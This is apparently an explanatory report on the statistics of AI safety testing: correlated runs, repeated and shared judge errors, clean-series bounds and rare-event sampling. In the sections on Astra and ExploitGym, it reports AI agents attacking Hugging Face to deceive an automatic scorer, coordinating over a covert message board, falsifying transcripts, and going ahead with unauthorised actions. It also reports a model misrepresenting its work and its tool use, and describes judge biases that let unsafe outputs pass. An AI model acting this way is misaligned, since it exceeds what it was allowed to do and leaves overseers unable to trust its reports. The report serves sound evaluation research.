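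Astra received 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than Sol in this simulation. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had shown signs of recognising a test, Astra received about 57% fewer. Stated recognition therefore doesn't explain why Astra looked safer than Sol, though the difference could still come from recognition the models didn't state.

A model that recognises a test may also behave more recklessly than it would in real use, because it believes that nothing around it is real. Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated in the UK institute's hacking exercises, and the institute could not yet tell how far this had influenced the attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly judges the targets to be fake, the 60 attacks in 499 runs are weak evidence of how it would behave on real networks. The institute was reluctant to rely on that explanation,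 because other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before taking harmful actions.

### Runs that communicated with one another

In July 2026, the assumption that separate runs are independent failed at OpenAI. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking tasks, and intended each to work in its own isolated virtual computer. But the agents all downloaded software from the same internal store, and some discovered that they could leave messages there by creating folders with meaningful names.

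*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes what followed from 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. The counts are approximate because the records were incomplete and METR had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much of the reading.

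Agents with the same task, which a tester would count as independent repeats, found one another and formed teams with what they called their "exact duplicates". Single agents also influenced others. In a random sample of 30, nine had at some point received work that originated with one coordinating agent. According to OpenAI, another agent paused because it recognised that an action was unauthorised, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO".

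The overall unsafe rate of 58% (700 attackers out of 1,200 participants) would be a poor estimate of how often an agent attacks when it works alone. Many joined only after reading what others had discovered, and METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. The number of runs would also be misleading, because even a correlation of 0.1 between them would make 1,200 runs only about as informative as ten independent runs for estimating an average.

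Properly isolating the runs would have restored independence, but it would also have hidden most of this behaviour, because an agent that can't communicate with others can't join a group attack. The danger from groups has to be tested separately, with each whole group counted as one run.

The choice of tasks also mattered. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. A test built only from solvable tasks would probably have shown little of the behaviour, however many agents took part.

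Even the transcripts were not fully reliable evidence. METR found that in roughly 7% of those it evaluated, an agent had in places made it look as if it had run a different command. The cases it saw were small experiments, but agents that share a technique for falsifying records could cause a detector to miss many runs at once, and those misses would not be independent.

OpenAI reports that Astra is much less inclined than GPT-5.6 Sol to seek contact with other agents. In a version of the ExploitGym test, 43% of a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs contained speculation about other agents and whether they could be reached, compared with under 4% of Astra's. Astra arguably attempted contact in 0.2% of runs. At that rate, an evaluation with 10,000 agents would still produce about 20 attempts, and a single first message on the July message board had attracted more than 50 agents within a few hours.

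### Isolating a patient and rolling back a model

Early detection is valuable in an epidemic because infections multiply. If each infected person infects 1.5 others, isolating one person at the start prevents the whole chain of infections that would follow, including about 7.6 in the fifth generation.

A faulty chatbot update normally does harm at a steady rate. If a service gives 100 million answers a day and an update makes one in 10,000 of them unsafe, users receive 10,000 unsafe answers a day. Withdrawing the update after one day instead of five prevents 40,000. The benefit grows in proportion to the time saved and doesn't compound as it would in an epidemic. However, a single confirmed flag can lead a company to correct the service for every user, whereas a positive COVID-19 test leads to the isolation of one person.

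Detecting unsafe behaviour before release prevents all of the public harm. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* account of what had become worse. The model was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking the user's permission. A single run can easily miss intermittent behaviours like these.

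The Hugging Face attack was closer to an epidemic, because unsafe behaviour spread from one agent to the next, so early detection would have helped more there. The first message between agents dates from 12 May, during training, and an internal OpenAI team noticed some of the activity in late May. But the people who responded when the software store failed in early July did not know what the agents had been doing. They rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the message board, and the agents had set up a new one by 8 July. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin stopping the runs, about seven weeks after the internal team first noticed the activity.

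The seven weeks at OpenAI were a delay between a positive finding and any action on it, like the wait for a PCR result, and more frequent testing would not have shortened it. OpenAI was not running its monitors of agents' reasoning on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

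## Does a classifier repeat its own mistakes?

Many classifiers are deterministic, so they always return the same verdict on the same text. AILuminate, the safety benchmark that Messing analysed, has used one since version 1.2. A deterministic classifier that misses an unsafe output once will miss it every time, so the correlation ρ between its verdicts is 1 and grading the output again adds no information.

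A language-model judge that samples its verdicts flags each output with some probability q. Suppose q is 0.6 for one unsafe output and 0.01 for another. Two or three gradings will probably catch the first, but the second would take about 100 on average.

### How often a second verdict differs

If two verdicts on the same output differ, one of them must be wrong. Suppose they differ on a share d of outputs. In half of those cases, on average, the first verdict is the wrong one. If the judge is wrong about a share e of outputs, a second grading therefore gets right a fraction

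d / (2e)

of the outputs that the first got wrong. (It also gets wrong an equal number that the first got right.)

For one recent safety judge, d is very small. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 graded each saved answer to 200 harmful prompts five times. The answers came from a small reasoning model and three retrained versions of it. All five verdicts agreed in 98.67% of cases, and the published figures imply that any two differed about 0.6% of the time. If the judge were wrong about 5% of the answers, a second grading would correct only about 6% of those errors.

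Older judges varied more, even at temperature zero. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) showed eleven models 2,303 pairs of answers and asked them twice which answer in each pair was safer. Mixtral 8x7B changed none of its verdicts, while GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7%. The judges agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 62–71% of pairs, so GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the majority on at least 29%. At most a tenth of those disagreements would have disappeared when it was asked again.

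Random variation between repeated verdicts also depends on the topic. In Messing's data, it was 33 times as large for responses about sex crimes as for specialised advice. Two verdicts would differ (d) about 6.6% of the time for sex crimes and 0.2% for specialised advice.

An average score can stay stable even when individual verdicts change. GPT-4 Turbo's changed verdicts moved the models' average win rates by only 0.5%, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) repeated its safety scoring three times on identical outputs and found very small deviations in the averages, but this doesn't show that the individual verdicts stayed the same.

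Judges can be far less consistent on tasks unrelated to safety. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation.

A judge can give consistent verdicts without repeating mistakes, since a perfect judge would also agree with itself every time. For example, *ReFigBench* (2026) found intraclass correlations of 0.78 to 0.89 when GPT-5.4 scored 10,000 reconstructed scientific figures three times. Part of that correlation exists because some figures were better than others. Measuring how often a judge repeats its mistakes requires knowing the right answers.

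### Ten verdicts from each of seven models

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 verdicts from seven open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models judged 250 answers to reasoning questions, and human labels recorded whether each answer matched a reference answer. About half of the answers were correct in a balanced set of 150, and 24% were correct in a harder set of 100.

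Each model judged every answer ten times at temperature 0.7 under each of three prompts. The first was the benchmark's own prompt, the second also asked the judge to rate the task's difficulty, and the third withheld the reference answer, so the judge had to solve the problem itself. In our terms, a wrong answer corresponds to an unsafe output, and accepting it is a miss.

To find ρ, Zhang and Martinez measured how much the share of acceptances varied from one answer to another. If a judge accepts an average share a of the answers and its ten verdicts on each are independent, the variance should be a(1 − a)/10. The actual variance is 1 + 9ρ times that. For Qwen3-32B the factor was 7.46, which gives ρ = 0.72. They calculated this separately for right and wrong answers, so that a judge would not appear to repeat its mistakes merely because it could tell the two apart.

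On the balanced set, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across the 21 combinations of model and prompt. Ten verdicts were therefore as useful as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones for estimating an average. The table gives the results for the benchmark's own prompt. The total error rate is the miss rate plus the false-alarm rate, so random guessing gives a total of 1.

| Judge | Total error rate | ρ | Worth of 3 verdicts | Worth of 10 | Worth of 20 | Limit |
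|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-1b-it | 0.91 | 0.89 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.81 | 1.89 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.71 | 1.24 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.41 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.11 | 0.81 | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.11 | 0.80 | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | 0.09 | 0.88 | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.13 | 0.72 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.39 |

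With this prompt, even an unlimited number of verdicts from one of these judges would be worth less than two independent ones. Across all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set, the limit ranged from 1.04 to 3.13 independent verdicts. Figures for numbers of verdicts other than ten are extrapolated from ten. Larger and more accurate judges did not have lower correlations. The least accurate judge and the most accurate one had the two highest correlations in the table.

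The median ρ over all 42 combinations was about 0.7, the value used earlier to illustrate correlated misses.

The judges' difficulty ratings poorly predicted which answers they would get wrong repeatedly. The ratings accounted for at most 35% of the excess variation, and for most models less than 15%. One judge put all 250 answers in the two easiest of five difficulty levels.

### When repeated mistakes look like correct verdicts

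Testers without human labels sometimes use a statistical model to estimate a judge's error rates from its repeated verdicts alone. The usual model is binomial and assumes that verdicts on the same output are conditionally independent.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 outputs are unsafe and the judge screens each output ten times. It passes the same 100 unsafe outputs every time and gets everything else right, so the tester sees 600 outputs with ten passes and 400 with ten flags. If misses were independent, a judge that misses 20% of unsafe outputs would pass a given unsafe output all ten times with a probability of only about 1 in 10 million. The binomial model's best fit is therefore a perfect judge and 600 safe outputs, which wrongly include the 100 misses.

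The binomial model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings in Zhang and Martinez's data, by a median of 0.31. None of its 95% intervals for the miss rate contained the value calculated from the human labels.

Their alternative is a beta-binomial model, which lets the probability of a flag vary from one output to the next, as in the beta model of repeated misses. It adds one unknown, ρ. On the balanced set, its 95% intervals contained the true miss rate in 19 of 21 settings, but they averaged 0.53 in width. A tester can learn very little about a miss rate from an interval running from 0.1 to 0.63, for example. On the harder set, the intervals contained the true miss rate in only 12 of 21 settings. In seven of the nine failures, the judge had no reference answer and accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, which violates the model's assumptions.

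### Why estimating ρ takes five verdicts

With N verdicts per output and no human labels, the only data are the shares of outputs that received each number of flags from 0 to N. These N + 1 shares add up to 1, so only N of them are independent. The beta-binomial model has four unknowns: the share of outputs that are unsafe, the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and ρ. Three verdicts per output are therefore too few to estimate all four.

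Four verdicts provide enough numbers to solve the equations, but there can be two solutions. In an example from Zhang and Martinez, the two situations below produce exactly the same pattern of verdicts.

| | Unsafe outputs | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 50% | 15% | 10% | 0.50 |
| The other solution | 75% | 38% | 5% | 0.71 |

A fifth verdict on each output separates the two. Zhang and Martinez proved that five verdicts per output are enough for almost every combination of the four unknowns.

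That proof assumes that the beta-binomial model is correct and that the tester has unlimited outputs. With realistic numbers, the estimates can be poor. In a simulation with 250 outputs, ten verdicts on each and a ρ of 0.75, the model estimated the total error rate at about 0.15 when the true rate was 0.25. Its 95% intervals contained the true value only 56% of the time. Doubling the number of verdicts hardly helped, because highly correlated verdicts add little information.

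Human labels make the task much easier. If people have confirmed that a set of outputs is unsafe, two gradings of each are enough to estimate ρ. The detector's average sensitivity s is the share of gradings that flag the output. If d is now the share of these unsafe outputs on which the two verdicts differ, then

ρ = 1 − d / (2s(1 − s)).

Suppose a tester has 200 confirmed unsafe outputs, the detector flags 70% on average, and its two verdicts differ on 25 of the outputs. Then d = 0.125 and ρ is about 0.70. The 95% range for ρ is roughly 0.6 to 0.8, accounting only for chance variation in the number of differing verdicts.

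Labels also improve the estimate of how common wrong answers are. Zhang and Martinez labelled 10% of the answers in each setting. Where the judge did better than guessing, the average error in the estimated share of right answers fell from 12 percentage points to 3. This drop overstates the benefit, because they chose the labelled answers so that the share of right ones nearly matched the whole sample. In a simulation with a poor judge and outputs chosen at random for labelling, 50 labels alone gave almost as good an estimate as the same labels combined with 5,000 of the judge's verdicts.

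But the labels did not help identify which unlabelled answers were wrong. If a judge consistently accepts a particular wrong answer, labels on other answers can't reveal that mistake. A tester who needs to find individual unsafe outputs needs a better detector or a person to read the outputs.

The study is strong evidence that judges can repeat their mistakes to this extent, but the exact values may not carry over to safety testing. Checking an answer against a reference is a different task from judging harm, where the boundary is often unclear. All seven judges were fairly small open models, and Zhang and Martinez turned off extended reasoning where they could. They also treated the human labels as correct, though they found some that were hard to settle. Safety judges also seem to rarely change their verdicts, so most of their mistakes must recur too, unless they are very accurate.

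### Fresh answers to the same prompt

The studies so far regraded fixed text. In repeated screening, the detector usually grades a new answer each time, so its mistakes may be less correlated. For example, a judge may miss unsafe instructions hidden in a story even though it would easily recognise them in a plain list.

Grading the same output twice gives an upper limit on this correlation. Let q again be the probability that the detector flags a particular unsafe output. Two gradings of the same output share everything that affects q, and their correlation is the variance of q across outputs divided by s(1 − s), as in the models of repeated misses.

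Two unsafe outputs drawn independently from the same prompt share only what the prompt makes them have in common. Their correlation is

variance of the prompts' average q / (s(1 − s)).

The correlation on fresh outputs can't exceed the correlation on regrading, because averages vary no more than the individual values behind them, but it can be much lower. For a deterministic classifier, the correlation on regrading is always 1, but on fresh outputs it could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.7 on regrading and half of the variation in q is between prompts, ρ is 0.35 on fresh outputs. With a sensitivity of 0.7, grading two unsafe outputs would then catch the behaviour 84% of the time, compared with 76% for grading one output twice.

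No published study seems to have measured this correlation for safety judges. Measuring it would require several human-confirmed unsafe answers to each of many prompts. Angell and colleagues collected 10,000 answers per request, but a judge labelled them, not people. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) comes closest. It tested whether six judges gave consistent verdicts when the same content was translated or paraphrased, using about 350 safety prompts in six languages. But a paraphrase keeps the meaning fixed, while a new run can produce an answer with a different meaning. The study also had no human reference labels, so its results cannot distinguish repeated mistakes from repeated correct verdicts.

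Some known weaknesses of judges would probably persist across fresh answers. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant paired each answer with a copy that differed only in beginning with an apology and a refusal. The two versions were equally safe, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic one almost every time. If a model habitually apologises before giving harmful instructions, a judge with this bias could miss the behaviour in run after run.

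False alarms can recur for similar reasons. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that language-model judges tend to overrate the harmfulness of vague agreement, such as promising a step-by-step guide without providing one. A model that often does this would trigger the same false alarm repeatedly.

All the runs in a series normally use the same judge instructions too. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge model 12 versions of its instructions. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that it labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Across the models tested, surface rewording accounted for most of this variation. If the chosen wording makes the judge too lenient, it affects every run in the series.

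Regrading also can't correct for an unusual set of answers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* shows this by comparing its original model with a version retrained with a common reinforcement-learning method.

| Test | Original model: unsafe answers | Retrained model: unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per prompt, first set | 7.0% | 10.0% |
| One answer per prompt, second set, graded five times | 10.0% | 5.5% |
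| Eight fresh answers per prompt | 15.4% | 15.3% |

After five gradings of the second set, the retrained model looked almost twice as safe as the original. With eight fresh answers per prompt, the difference disappeared. The overall rates are higher in the last row, perhaps partly because the software generated those answers at temperature 0.6 and the others at zero.

### Do different judges make the same mistakes?

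A different judge might catch what the first one always misses, but the more their mistakes overlap, the less the second judge adds.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even after allowing for company and architecture.

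These percentages do not directly measure how often two safety detectors fail together. A detector has only two possible verdicts, so two detectors that are both wrong about an output always agree. For screening, the important quantity is how often both are wrong about the same output. Random choice is also a low standard for comparison, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and both people and models choose them more often.

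*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much two models agree beyond what independent models of the same accuracy would show. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. On this measure too, models' mistakes became more similar as capability increased. Better judges should make fewer mistakes, but a second strong judge may correct a smaller share of those that remain.

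A judge can also share mistakes with the model it is checking. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues compared nine judges' scores for 39 models and found that judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. These studies tested knowledge and reasoning. If the same holds for safety, a detector built on the model under test, or on a closely related model, may miss harms that the model itself fails to recognise.

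Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured whether judges fail on the same items. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones for estimating an average. When all nine chose the same label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

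Choosing judges from different companies barely lowered the correlation between them. The average was 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.60. Changing the prompt wording or the temperature made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

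Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

Even so, a second judge is probably more useful than a second verdict from the same judge. If each judge has a sensitivity of 0.7 and the correlation between them is 0.39, the second would catch about 43% of the unsafe outputs that the first missed. Regrading by the same judge, with a correlation of 0.7, would catch 21%, and an independent judge would catch 70%. The two correlations come from different tasks, so it is uncertain how large this advantage would be for safety judges.

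Safety judges disagree with one another more than with themselves. Larsen compared Llama 70B with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judges of refusals and found agreement of 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.96 for agreement with itself. Much of the disagreement in Messing's data was about particular responses, not just how strict each judge was overall.

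However, safety judges share some biases. Nine of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's eleven judges, from four companies, strongly preferred the version with the apology. The two exceptions were models from Cohere, where Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant work. Panels of judges were less affected, but even the best panel remained sensitive to apologies. The effect was smaller in more realistic comparisons between different models' answers, where adding apologies shifted win rates by up to 15 percentage points.

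*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that developers often combine several safeguards without checking whether they fail on the same cases. It also cites earlier work showing that an attacker who exploits a weakness shared by all of a system's classifiers can defeat the whole system with no more effort than defeating one classifier would take. Testers can look for such weaknesses by giving each detector the same human-confirmed unsafe outputs and counting the outputs that every detector misses.

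## What does a long series of clean results show?

A series of runs is clean if the detector flags none of them. A long clean series makes a high unsafe rate implausible, but it doesn't prove that the rate is zero, because a low rate could easily produce the same result. The formula for the chance of a true flag also gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean series.

### The highest rate that fits the result

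If a prompt has unsafe rate p and the detector is perfect, n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the rate, the smaller this probability. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which it has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, this bound is close to 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to 1983 work by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 300 clean runs, the bound is 1.0%.

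With an imperfect detector, the chance of no true flag is (1 − ps)^n, so the bound applies to the product ps. The bound on p itself is about 3/(ns), or 1.4% for 300 runs and s = 0.7. False alarms don't loosen this bound if people correctly identify them all as false, because the number of true flags is still zero.

| Clean runs | Bound if s = 1 | Bound if s = 0.7 | Unsafe outputs per million uses at the s = 0.7 bound |
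|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 14,000 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.20% | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.043% | 430 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.00010% | 0.00014% | 1.4 |

The sensitivity s is an estimate, so a cautious tester would use a low value. If s could plausibly be as low as 0.5, the bound after 300 clean runs is 2.0%.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such series would be clean. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

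Kaur therefore compares how well two possible rates explain the same result. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, is about 14 times as likely if the unsafe rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%. A benchmark of that size therefore gives strong evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. Even a single harmful answer among the 520 would favour a rate of 0.5% over 1%, because a 1% rate would produce about five on average.

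The bound also assumes that the tester doesn't keep trying until a series comes out clean. Suppose a developer patches a model after every failed series and tests the new version, but the patches leave the unsafe rate at 1%. Each version has a 4.9% chance of 300 clean runs, so the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 40%.

### Thirty runs on each of ten prompts

Three hundred runs are much less informative if they come from only a few prompts. Suppose a tester picks ten prompts at random and runs each 30 times, and every prompt fails either always or never, as in the patchy model described earlier. One run of each prompt would have been enough, so the tester really has ten clean results. They bound the share of failing prompts at

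1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26%.

More runs of the same ten prompts would not lower this bound. If the detector also misses every failure on 30% of the failing prompts, the bound rises to 37%.

Real prompts usually lie between the two extremes. The next table gives the bound on the average unsafe rate for different values of ρ, which here measures how similar the runs of one prompt are. The middle column assumes that unsafe rates follow a beta distribution, and the last column replaces n with the effective number of repeats. Both columns assume a perfect detector.

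| ρ between runs of one prompt | Bound, beta distribution | Bound, effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 7.4% | 14% |
| 1 | 26% | 26% |

Kaur treats the effective number as a rough guide and recommends the beta approach, which also rests on an assumption. If the prompts instead fall into one group that never fails and another that shares a single unsafe rate, the bound at ρ = 0.1 is 3.4% rather than 2.2%. The tester can't tell from a clean series which assumption is right, or even estimate ρ, because the series contains no failures to compare. The tester has to take ρ from other data, such as an earlier model's failures.

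Using many different prompts doesn't fully solve the problem, because benchmark authors often write them from templates. For families of 25 similar prompts with ρ = 0.1, Kaur calculates that the effective number of prompts is 29% of the nominal number.

Published results don't always make clear what the developer counted. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports four failures on 328 held-out prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and counted a prompt as a failure if at least one answer was bad. For one of the four prompts, about half of the sampled answers were bad. Readers can't work out from these figures what share of the answers were harmful, which matters more to users.

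### Failures that the detector never flags

If the detector never flags a certain kind of failure, its sensitivity to that kind is zero and 3/(ns) has no finite value. The model could fail in this way on every run and the series would still be clean.

An average sensitivity can hide this. The detector in the earlier example recognises only seven of ten kinds of unsafe output. After 300 clean runs, the combined rate of those seven kinds is below 1.0%, but the other three could occur at any rate. The 1.4% figure is right only if the model's unsafe outputs are spread over the ten kinds in the same proportions as the outputs used to measure s. That may well be false for a model trained to avoid this detector's flags, since the training would mainly have removed the seven kinds the detector recognises.

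Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the whole test on a model known to have the problem and measuring how often the test finds it. This guards against relying on a test that would find nothing in any model. The measured detection rate still overstates the value of a clean result if the model under test recognises the test and the control model does not.

### A million uses

Suppose a model fails once in a million uses and people use it a million times. The expected number of failures is 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1. The chance of at least one is

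1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 = 63%,

because the failures may fall unevenly, with none in one million uses and two or three in the next. People send language models billions of requests a day, as Angell and colleagues point out, and at this rate every billion would bring about a thousand failures.

A tester with a perfect detector needs about three million clean runs to bound the rate of unsafe behaviour at one in a million. That is affordable for short chat answers, but agent tasks at a dollar each would cost $3 million.

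OpenAI has tried to bring its tests closer to this scale by replaying real conversations. It removes the old model's last answer from de-identified ChatGPT conversations and has the new model write a replacement. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

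In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and then measured them after release. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages and found 35.2, seemingly mainly because the replay environment differed from the real service. At the predicted rate, 10,000 replays would have had an 84% chance of containing no cases, whereas 10,000 real messages would have contained three or four on average at the measured rate. A clean series in the replay environment could therefore have given false reassurance.

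*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a test for dangerous tasks with several steps. The test starts an agent at each step in turn, with the earlier steps already done for it. Suppose the task has four steps and the agent fails all ten runs at each. If its success rate were 8.8% at every step, the probability of 40 failures in a row would be 2.5%, so 8.8% is a 97.5% upper confidence bound on the success rate at each step when the steps are equally hard.

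How many attempts are then safe depends on what a failure costs the agent. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, each streak has a chance of about 0.088^4, or 1 in 17,000, and the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the limit is 10 attempts. (Each try at a single step counts as an attempt.)

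These limits assume that the agent's chance of succeeding at the next step never exceeds the rate measured in the test, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The test doesn't check this assumption, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how badly correlation can violate it. For example, on 1% of occasions an agent might be in a state where every step succeeds, and otherwise every step fails. Each step tested separately would have a 1% success rate. If the steps were independent, two would both succeed on the first try once in 10,000 times, but this agent succeeds at both once in 100.

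### Sampling from a model that fails more often

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) explains that when failures are rare enough, direct sampling will almost certainly give an estimate of exactly zero. *Importance sampling* avoids this by taking answers from a modified model that fails more often, then correcting for the modification.

Let P(x) be the probability that the original model writes the answer x, and Q(x) the probability that the modified model does. The software can calculate both by multiplying the probabilities of the successive word fragments. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge flags the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The tester draws k answers from the modified model and estimates the original model's rate as

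(1/k) × the sum of h(x) × P(x)/Q(x) over the k answers.

The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the answer's weight. An answer that the modified model writes 2,000 times as often as the original model does counts as 1/2,000 of a failure.

For example, suppose the original model gives an unsafe answer once in 10,000 runs and the modified model once in five, with each unsafe answer becoming 2,000 times more common. Among 500 answers from the modified model, about 100 will be unsafe. Each has a weight of 1/2,000, so their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. Direct sampling would need about 1.25 million runs to be equally precise.

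Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by a smaller factor, 10 to 20, because in practice some unsafe answers become much more common than others and the weights vary. They made their modified models by steering, or changing the numbers that pass between a model's layers while it writes. They compared these numbers for harmful and harmless requests, found a direction associated with refusal and partly removed it. To keep the modified model close to the original, they could blend the two models' word probabilities or return to the original after the first few words. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

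They checked the estimates against direct sampling with 10,000 answers per request. This is a good check for rates well above 1 in 10,000. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, direct sampling has a 37% chance of finding no unsafe answer, and they left requests with no unsafe answers out of the comparison. Some published estimates are far lower, down to 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, and no feasible amount of direct sampling could confirm them.

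The method also requires that the modified model can produce every answer the original model can, which is known as the support condition. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, state that it is sufficient here for the condition to hold for the unsafe answers. If the original model fails in two ways, each once in 10,000 runs, and the modified model can produce only one of them, the estimate will settle at half the true rate however many samples the tester takes.

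Barely meeting the condition is little better. Suppose the modified model produces the second kind of failure only once in a million runs. A set of 500 samples will nearly always miss it and give too low an estimate. If one appears, its weight is 0.0001/0.000001 = 100, and the estimated rate jumps to 20%. The estimates are correct on average, but almost none is close to the truth. Yang and colleagues emphasise that the samples can look stable even when they miss a whole group of failures.

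Yang and colleagues' own method adjusts the model's weights step by step to make the event more likely, while limiting how far the modified model moves from the original. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, it doesn't need starting examples of the failure. For events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. But the models were small, and the events were appearances of particular word fragments in text, which a computer can check exactly. The estimates were also rough: on GPT-2, with 128 samples each, 95% of them were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

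Both methods require access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. Dorman and colleagues describe another approach, which repeatedly cuts a text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and tends to keep changes that make the text more extreme. They used it to study unusually hard-to-read children's stories from a very small model. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, it found no events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

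### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest prompts

A test may contain 1,000 prompts while users will send 100,000, and the riskiest of those is probably worse than anything in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how much worse from how quickly risk rises among the riskiest test prompts.

They start with each prompt's probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour and convert it to a score,

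ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions ln S is close to a straight line at the high end:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores. In a set of n prompts, about one will have a score in the top 1/n, so they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

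ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

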